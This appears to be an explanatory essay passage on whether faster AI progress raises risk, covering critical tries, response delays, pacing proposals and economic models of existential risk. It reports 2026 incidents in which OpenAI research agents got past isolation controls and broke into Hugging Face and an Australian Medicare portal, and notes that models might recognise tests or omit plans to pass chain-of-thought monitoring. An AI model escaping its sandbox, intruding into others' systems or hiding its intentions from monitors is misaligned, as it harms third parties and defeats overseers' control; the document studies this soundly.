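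What remains in dispute is how much of the evidence from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. Suppose that, without such evidence, each critical try would fail with probability q. If the evidence removes a share c of that risk, the chance of at least one failure in n independent tries is

P = 1 − [1 − q(1 − c)]^n

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next. He suggests that a single try has about a one in three chance of failing, before accounting for problems such as competition between companies. The table uses that number for q.

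| Share of risk that the evidence removes | One critical try | Three tries | Five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 70% | 87% |
| Half | 17% | 42% | 60% |
| Nine tenths | 3% | 10% | 16% |

Two people who agree on everything else can reach opposite conclusions if one thinks the evidence removes nine tenths of the risk and the other thinks it removes none. Nobody knows how much it removes. Researchers can test whether a safety method developed on one generation of AI still works on the next. Repeated failures would support Yudkowsky, but successes would be weaker evidence against him, because both generations would be too weak to take over.

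Kokotajlo also points out that a rocket can't tell whether it is being tested, so it behaves the same way either way, but an AI may be able to tell. Tests that an AI can't recognize, or reliable ways of reading its intentions directly, would therefore do more to settle the question than a larger number of ordinary tests.

### The Hugging Face incident

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a strategy in which developers give top priority to safeguards that let them catch and fix an AI with the wrong goals, even if they cannot get its goals right at first. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested whether a company could do this in practice.

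During internal tests of their hacking abilities, several OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. The failure was serious but not critical, because people could investigate it and change the tests.

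OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July. It asked the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its account of what the models had done, and the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis the same day.

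OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which include much of the lead-up to the break-in but not its origins. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment (giving AI the intended goals) as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

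OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists four kinds of change:

- stricter limits on what research models can reach, with regular automated security tests
- monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work
- changes to training, and more checks for misaligned behaviour
- a centralized team or process for responding to incidents

OpenAI also says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the models' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company already had a useful safeguard but had not applied it to these tests. That makes the mistake easier to fix, but it also suggests that OpenAI took too few precautions with an unreleased model.

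The incident supports Christiano and Marks in that dangerous behaviour appeared in systems too weak to cause an irrecoverable disaster. OpenAI traced what had happened, outside researchers studied it, and the company began to change its methods. OpenAI now has evidence from a real break-in, which is more informative than a small-scale imitation. The failure also exposed faults that its precautions had not, which fits the pattern Wildavsky described.

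The incident supports Yudkowsky because the warning signs did not lead OpenAI to prevent the break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. In a critical try, such a discovery would come too late. The isolation meant to make the experiment safe failed, which casts doubt on the assumption that researchers can always experiment safely even on weaker systems.

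Some repairs may work better than others on more capable models. Stricter limits on network access should make an escape harder for any model. But monitoring the chain of thought works only as long as models write down what they intend to do, and a model that learned to leave its plans out could pass the same checks while becoming more dangerous.

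## Whether faster change leaves too little time to respond

OpenAI had weeks of warning signs before its models broke into Hugging Face. A warning helps only if people can act on it before the harm occurs, and many writers argue that faster progress leaves too little time for that:

1. Institutions need time to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry it out.
2. This delay stays about the same however fast a technology improves.
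3. A shorter doubling time therefore means more change, and more danger, before each response takes effect.

### How much changes during a delay

If a technology doubles every T months and a response takes D months, the technology improves during the response by a factor of

R = 2^(D/T)

The table uses the two doubling times that bracket most estimates for METR's time horizon.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
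|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 18 months | 6-fold | 23-fold |
| 36 months | 35-fold | 512-fold |

Suppose a regulator starts drafting a rule when the best models have a time horizon of one hour, and the rule takes effect 18 months later. By then the horizon will be about 6 hours if it doubles every seven months, or 23 hours if it doubles every four. At the faster pace, the rule would have to take effect within about 10 months to keep the increase to sixfold.

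If the doubling time stays at four months, however, every 18-month delay brings the same 23-fold change. That change grows only if the doubling time falls.

The arithmetic is also a poor guide to danger. A 23-fold rise in the horizon corresponds to a gain of only about 22 points on Epoch's index, which sounds much less alarming, and the danger may follow neither scale. For example, a model might be almost no help in making a pathogen until it can solve the hardest step, and then suddenly help a great deal. The time left would depend on how many doublings away that point is, which nobody knows.

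### Ninety-seven days in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages the government released in November.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
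|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

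If models' capabilities doubled every four months, they would have improved about 1.7-fold between the breach and the announcement. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, at least six months after the breach.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. But 83 of the 97 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in the government. The company found the breach only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. It then waited about another month before telling the government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to finish investigating first. OpenAI has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

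All of these delays were avoidable. Automatic monitoring could have flagged the agent's behaviour within hours, and OpenAI could have phoned the agency instead of writing to a public inbox that staff checked once a day.

### Are delays fixed?

Legislation is often slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out about halfway through that period, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had hardly covered.

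Authorities that already have the necessary powers can act much faster. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model in three days. But another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia more than four months earlier, so the FAA was slow to respond to the first warning. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Automation can shorten some delays further. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition between automated hacking and defence systems that ended in 2016. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, points out that the defences had to respond in seconds instead of days or weeks. Parliaments can't debate at that speed, but they don't have to if they have decided in advance who may act and on what evidence. The second premise is therefore too strong, because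 people can choose to shorten some delays, even though others are hard to shorten.

### Too early to know, too late to change

Acting earlier is also difficult, because people don't yet know what harm a new technology will do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People could easily change a technology's course while it is new, but once they know its harms, so much depends on it that changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge recounts that a British royal commission in the early days of the car thought its worst problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time the deaths and pollution became obvious, people had already built their towns around cars.

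Collingridge recommended decisions that let people find mistakes quickly and correct them easily. Faster progress makes this harder if it leaves people less time to study each version of a technology before the next one arrives. But a technology becomes hard to change because people depend on it, and that takes adoption as well as technical progress. If a technology improves fast but spreads slowly, society may have longer to change course.

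In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the dilemma to explain his company's position on regulation. He argues that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks, so Anthropic supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft, under which independent testers would examine the most powerful models and the government could block dangerous ones.

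This is a reasonable way to handle the dilemma, though waiting also suited a company that would have had to obey the rules. Amodei worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind AI's progress. A measure that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.

### Misjudging exponential growth

People may also notice a problem late because they misjudge how fast it is growing. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria tested this by asking people to extend a short series of numbers or a graph by intuition. One series was a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index should reach about 22,000.

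It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Their errors were larger when growth was faster. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their answers. Wagenaar and Han Timmers later found that showing people more data points did not help either.

The way researchers describe growth affects how well people judge it. In *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases* (2020), Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele asked people to judge the benefit of measures that slow an epidemic. Most participants drastically underestimated how many infections the measures would prevent. The error shrank when the researchers gave doubling times instead of daily growth rates. When they asked how much time the measures would gain, the median answer was correct.

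These experiments tested intuition, and a government can hire someone to do the calculations. But ministers and voters still have to believe the result, and the forecasters who underestimated AI in 2022 included experts and people with excellent forecasting records. The bias probably delays some responses, but it can't explain why other people expected AI to progress faster than it did.

### A century of change in a decade

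MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI that can replace human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. To illustrate, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the actual talks, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

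The missile crisis is a vivid example but not a very good one, because its length depended on ships, diplomats and the construction of launch sites, not all of which faster research would have sped up. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognize that if everything accelerated equally, history would just happen sooner. Their argument depends on some things not accelerating, which they compare to a century with the usual amount of technological change in which everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day.

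They base their case for the acceleration itself on research effort. They estimate that the work AI systems can do is growing about 25-fold a year and human research effort about 4 per cent, and they describe the first as growing more than 500 times faster. That is true of the yearly percentages but exaggerates the gap, because AI's effort doubles every 2.6 months and human effort about every 18 years, a ratio of about 80. Even so, if AI ever matched the total work of human researchers and kept growing at anything like this rate, it would soon do nearly all research. How much faster technology would then advance depends on how much harder ideas become to find and how many experiments have to run at the speed of physical processes.

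MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest preparing in advance, for instance by building AI tools that help people make decisions and removing rules that needlessly keep governments from using them. They also want early work on institutions for new problems, such as the rights of digital beings. Such preparation would shorten the delay in responding, whether or not a full century of progress arrives in ten years.

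### Slowing down to gain time

The other way to gain time is to slow the technology. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors on its own. He still asked governments for only limited rules until they had stronger evidence of danger.

By September, Amodei had changed his mind. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he did so because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, but he argued that an extra year or two before models reach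 critical levels could now greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic countries and their companies would agree on limits to the pace, and the United States would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic adopted the first step immediately, and OpenAI promised to match it. But Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

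On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for an American law, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei describes these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

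Suppose that each doubling takes one new generation of models, that a generation takes four months, and that all progress stops during the wait.

| Wait per generation | Doubling time | Change in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 23-fold |
| 14 days | 4.5 months | 16-fold |
| 60 days | 6.0 months | 8-fold |
| 90 days | 7.0 months | 6-fold |

On these assumptions, a 90-day wait would restore the seven-month doubling time. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Even the full effect might not gain the year or two Amodei wants. If a dangerous level is 12 months away at the current pace, a seven-month doubling time would put it 21 months away, a gain of nine months.

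Some critics object to the plan's author. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the pace, but it is irrelevant to whether the pace is too fast. Amodei also says voluntary measures aren't enough.

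Others doubt that the measures are strong enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests the United States could start with its own companies and seek an international agreement later. It argues that this would slow China too, because American models would be less capable.

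### Does slow adoption give society time?

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the outside world already slows the spread of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish improvements in AI methods from the products companies build with them and people's use of those products. The last two take much longer because companies have to test products where mistakes could do serious harm, and workers and organizations have to change their habits, as factory owners did with electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would leave time to respond.

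Business surveys support them on the pace of adoption. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 8 per cent of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 13.5 per cent in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025, which means the share doubled about every 18 months. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4 per cent in late 2023 to about 9 per cent in mid-2025. It roughly doubled again when the bureau changed the question to include any business function, which shows how much such figures depend on wording.

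A company counts as a user even if it uses AI very little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. If harm depends on how widely people use AI, the danger would double during an 18-month delay at the European pace of adoption, compared with a 23-fold rise in the time horizon.

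Ajeya Cotra replies that some harms don't depend on wide use. AI can't replace every worker until even the most cautious hospital or law firm adopts it, but a single user could cause the first disaster, and criminals don't wait for regulators to approve a product. She worries most about companies that use AI mainly to develop better AI, since the public might see little change until the results suddenly left the laboratory.

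The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents support her on this point. In both, models that OpenAI was using internally broke into other organizations' systems, so how quickly businesses adopt AI made no difference. Both did limited damage, and neither shows that a much larger incident would come without warning. Narayanan expects warnings as long as people measure the right things, and prefers defences that improve through small failures.

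Narayanan and Cotra agree on evidence that could bring their views closer. Narayanan said he would substantially change his views if AI companies were quickly giving their own systems broad authority, such as to lead teams and move large sums of money. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI plays a mostly assisting role in their work, which falls short of that, though METR's assessment is the kind of measurement both Narayanan and Cotra wanted.

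## Whether faster progress raises or lowers the total risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that people who want civilization to survive should usually want technology to advance faster, although slower progress seems safer if institutions respond slowly. They accept that progress may raise the danger for decades, but their claim is about the probability that an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare) ever happens.

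### Less time at each dangerous level

Adding up the hazard rate over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X. The chance of survival is then

S = e^(−X)

A hazard rate of 1 per cent a year for 50 years gives an X of 0.5 and a 61 per cent chance of survival. If the danger belongs to one stage of technology, and people get through it in 25 years instead of 50, X falls to 0.25 and the chance of survival rises to 78 per cent.

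The same reasoning works when the hazard rate changes along the way. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard rate at that level, and s the speed of progress, dA/dt. Since dt = dA/s,

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ (δ(A)/s) dA

The first integral adds up the risk by year, and the second adds it up by level of technology. As long as technology keeps advancing, people pass through every level once, and the speed only determines how long they stay there. Doubling the speed therefore halves X. People's total risk would be lower with faster progress, even though they would see the danger rise more steeply and might conclude that the speed was endangering them.

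This argument applies to state risk, which builds up for as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are an example, because every year brings another chance of war or accident. If technology stopped advancing, the hazard rate would stay constant, and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that returning to the technology of 1924 would not help for long, since people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

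### If the danger never passes

A temporary acceleration lowers X only if X is finite. A permanent one can also make an infinite X finite, if the hazard rate was already falling towards zero but too slowly. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, as in Shovelain and Turchin's model, a catastrophe is certain eventually, however fast technology advances. Acceleration can't make it more likely, but can make it happen sooner. A society that stopped at a hazard rate of 0.01 per cent a year could expect to last 10,000 years, while one that accelerated to a permanent rate of 0.1 per cent could expect only 1,000.

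In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what would happen if all progress came ten years sooner. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance because of an asteroid, people lose ten years at today's standard of living and gain ten more at the highest standard they ever reach. If the end also comes ten years sooner, they just lose ten years. Ord concludes that the value of advancing progress depends on whether it also hastens humanity's end. Because people know so little about that, he suggests paying more attention to which kinds of progress to advance.

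People who hope for a long future usually believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils" that will pass. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in 2022 that they mostly assert this without defending it, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree.

The belief also requires the hazard rate to keep falling. If the rate fell from 1 per cent a year to 0.01 per cent and stayed there, the chance of surviving the next 10,000 years would be 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving for ever would be zero. Even if the rate kept falling in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years, the chance of surviving for ever would still be zero, so it has to fall faster than that.

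### How wealth might buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the danger to fall because people will pay more for safety as they get richer. Economists have proposed a similar pattern, the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a poor country industrializes and falls once its people can afford to clean up. Aschenbrenner applied the idea to the survival of civilization in an early draft, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019).

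In the 2024 model, technology sets the most that people could consume, A, and they actually consume a share x of it. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a profitable but risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant. Better technology raises the hazard rate, and sacrifices for safety lower it. At first people are poor and value every extra dollar highly, so they sacrifice nothing and the hazard rate rises. Once they are rich enough, an extra dollar means less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up a growing share of output and the hazard rate falls. Faster growth brings that stage forward. The prospect of a richer future can also make people more careful before they get there.

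This requires three assumptions:

- β must be greater than α. People can then lower the hazard rate by keeping their consumption constant and spending all further gains on safety.
- The value of extra consumption must fall quickly. Doubling consumption multiplies the value of an extra dollar by 2^(−γ), and γ must exceed 1, so that the value falls by more than half. With a γ of 1 or less, a catastrophe is certain in this model.
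- Somebody must set safety policy well for the whole world. This planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future, but must weigh the costs and benefits correctly.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the hazard rate is now about 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard rate peaks in about 25 years, and civilization has a 65 per cent chance of surviving for ever. But the formulas imply that the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. More than nine tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak.

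In the model, a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points, while cutting the hazard rate by a tenth at every date would raise it by about 3 points. So even in this model, a modest improvement in safety would raise the chance of survival more than a very large acceleration would.

With these figures, lasting survival is possible with exponential growth but not with linear growth, because linear growth would make people richer too slowly for the hazard rate to fall fast enough.

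Some evidence suggests that wealth buys safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data. But people can buy protection from ordinary accidents for themselves or demand it from their own government, whereas protection against the end of civilization benefits everyone, including countries that don't pay for it. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or little more than a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure probably greatly understates the total sacrifice, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and much of the spending on smaller disasters.

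A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's forum post about the early draft, objects that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear defeat, no matter how rich they are. The Cold War supports this objection. The number of nuclear warheads grew for four decades while the superpowers got richer, and it fell after their relations improved. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise warns that lack of coordination could prevent the Kuznets curve. It adds that an advanced AI's values could be locked in before anyone recognized the danger, and wealth would then come too late to help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

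### Protection that keeps its own timetable

Their simplest argument assumes that acceleration brings everything forward equally, including protection. But some protection depends on slow institutions or on trials that have to follow patients for years. Suppose a dangerous technology would normally arrive in year 30 and full protection against it in year 40, with a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year in between.

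| What moves faster | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 30 | Year 40 | 10 | 9.5% |
| Both, at double speed | Year 15 | Year 20 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Only the dangerous technology | Year 15 | Year 40 | 25 | 22% |
| Only the protection | Year 30 | Year 20 | 0 | 0% |

The second row is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument, and the third is the usual fear about rapid progress.

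They also give an extreme example in which acceleration turns a finite cumulative risk into an infinite one. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, while protection divides the hazard by (1 + t)² regardless of how fast technology grows. The hazard rate is therefore proportional to (1 + t)^(k−2). If k is 0.5, the rate falls as (1 + t)^(−1.5), and the cumulative risk over all time is finite. If faster progress raises k to 1.2, the rate falls only as (1 + t)^(−0.8), and the cumulative risk grows without limit. The table assumes that the hazard rate starts at 1 per cent a year in both cases.

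| Chance of surviving | k = 0.5 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 98% | 93% |
| 1,000 years | 98% | 86% |
| 1 million years | 98% | 48% |
| For ever | 98% | 0% |

Acceleration clearly does harm here, but the catastrophe, though certain, may be very far off. Likewise, even if stopping progress makes a catastrophe inevitable, it may not come soon. At a constant hazard rate of 0.001 per cent a year, civilization would last 100,000 years on average, which is long enough for people to change their minds about stopping.

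The last row of the first table is an example of what Bostrom in 2002 called differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research.

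It is hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which sounds purely defensive but might make a country more willing to strike first because it felt safe from retaliation. Geoengineering could limit global warming, but it could also disrupt the Indian monsoon and the harvests that depend on it. In 2002 Bostrom himself listed surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies that could reduce risk, which Nielsen doubts many people would do today.

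Nielsen suggests having independent evaluators regularly reconsider such judgements. His examples are a good reason to be careful with technologies with many uses, but not to doubt clear cases such as fire-resistant building materials. Even in doubtful cases, deciding which technology should come first seems easier than deciding how fast all technology should advance.

### Danger from the steps themselves

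State risk builds up over time, so faster progress reduces it. Transition risk comes from the step to a new level, such as the first test of a new kind of bomb or the first use of a more powerful AI. The economist Charles Jones describes technological development as "Russian roulette", in which each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster. If ten steps each have a 1 per cent chance of ending civilization, the chance of surviving them all is about 90 per cent, whether they take ten years or a hundred. Stopping early would avoid the risk from the remaining steps.

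Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalize this by making the hazard rate proportional to s^ζ, where s is again the speed of progress. The cumulative risk from a given series of steps is then proportional to s^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the cumulative risk, as in Jones's model. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the cumulative risk by 41 per cent, and if ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed lowers it by 29 per cent.

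Rushing probably pushes ζ above 1, because people have less time to learn from one step before taking the next. Suppose each of five steps has a 2 per cent chance of disaster if people learn nothing from the earlier ones, but studying the results of each step makes the next half as risky as the last. Taking the time to study the results then lowers the total risk from 9.6 per cent to 3.8 per cent.

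Some safety measures, however, cost less per experiment when many experiments happen together. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, can protect against many biological experiments at once. For this reason, acceleration can lower transition risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model even when ζ is somewhat above 1, if policy is optimal. They admit that the model exaggerates this effect, since some measures, such as protective equipment, have to be bought for every laboratory.

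Most dangerous technologies probably involve both kinds of risk. The next table compares two worlds that pass through the same levels of technology, with ζ equal to 2. At normal speed, each has a cumulative risk of 0.10. In the first world, 0.08 is state risk and 0.02 is transition risk, and in the second the amounts are reversed. Doubling the speed halves the state risk and doubles the transition risk.

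| Speed | Cumulative risk, mostly state risk | Cumulative risk, mostly transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Normal | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Double | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Four times | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The two worlds are equally dangerous at normal speed, but people should speed up in the first and slow down in the second.

The revised version of the paper puts more emphasis on this trade-off. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". The business blog 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), quotes a passage in which this rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk. 2PM takes this to mean that people can outrun risk, but a positive rate may be well below the current one, as in the second world.

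### What a delay buys

A delay also gives people time to work on safety. One more month at the present level adds the current monthly hazard rate, h, to the cumulative risk. If safety work during that month removes a share σ of the remaining risk, X, waiting lowers the total when

σ × X > h

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this rule to superintelligence. It guesses that each year of safety research would lower the risk from AI by about 1 percentage point. Ord's estimates for nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural disasters add up to no more than about 0.003 per cent a year, so waiting would remove over 300 times as much risk as it added. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the ratio would still be ten to one. Both results depend on the 1-point guess. The essay also notes that other new technologies,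 such as synthetic biology, may be more dangerous than the risks counted above, and that a well-behaved superintelligence could help against them.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models both kinds of risk for a single AI company. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. These figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements.

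Rules that shift most computing power away from developing better AI delay the endpoint by a year. If safety research achieves nothing, this delay raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models stay in use for longer. Under a different policy, the company spends the first year only on safety, then develops AI at the original pace while all its spare computing power still goes to safety. Its customers get nothing for two and a half years. This policy reduces the probability of catastrophe to 2 per cent if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. If the research is only 69 per cent as productive, the probability is 8 per cent.

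The effect of a pause also depends on when it happens. At the start of Gan's scenario, the hazard rate during a pause is only about 0.2 per cent a month, while a month of safety research at the usual rate removes 8 per cent of all later risk. By the rule above, pausing at that point removes about 50 times as much risk as it adds. Near the end, the hazard rate is more than 200 times higher and little risk remains, so a pause could add more risk than it removes.

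This supports a commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, who doubted that hurrying makes sense if risk is still low and will peak at a high level later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model leaves out this possibility because people in it can become safer only by advancing technology.

Whether speed helps therefore depends on the danger. Nuclear weapons already exist, so much of their risk builds up every year, and progress that brings better safeguards sooner can reduce it. With a technology nobody has built yet, waiting itself adds little risk, and whether it helps depends mainly on how much safer people can make the technology in the meantime. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much AI safety research reduces the hazard.
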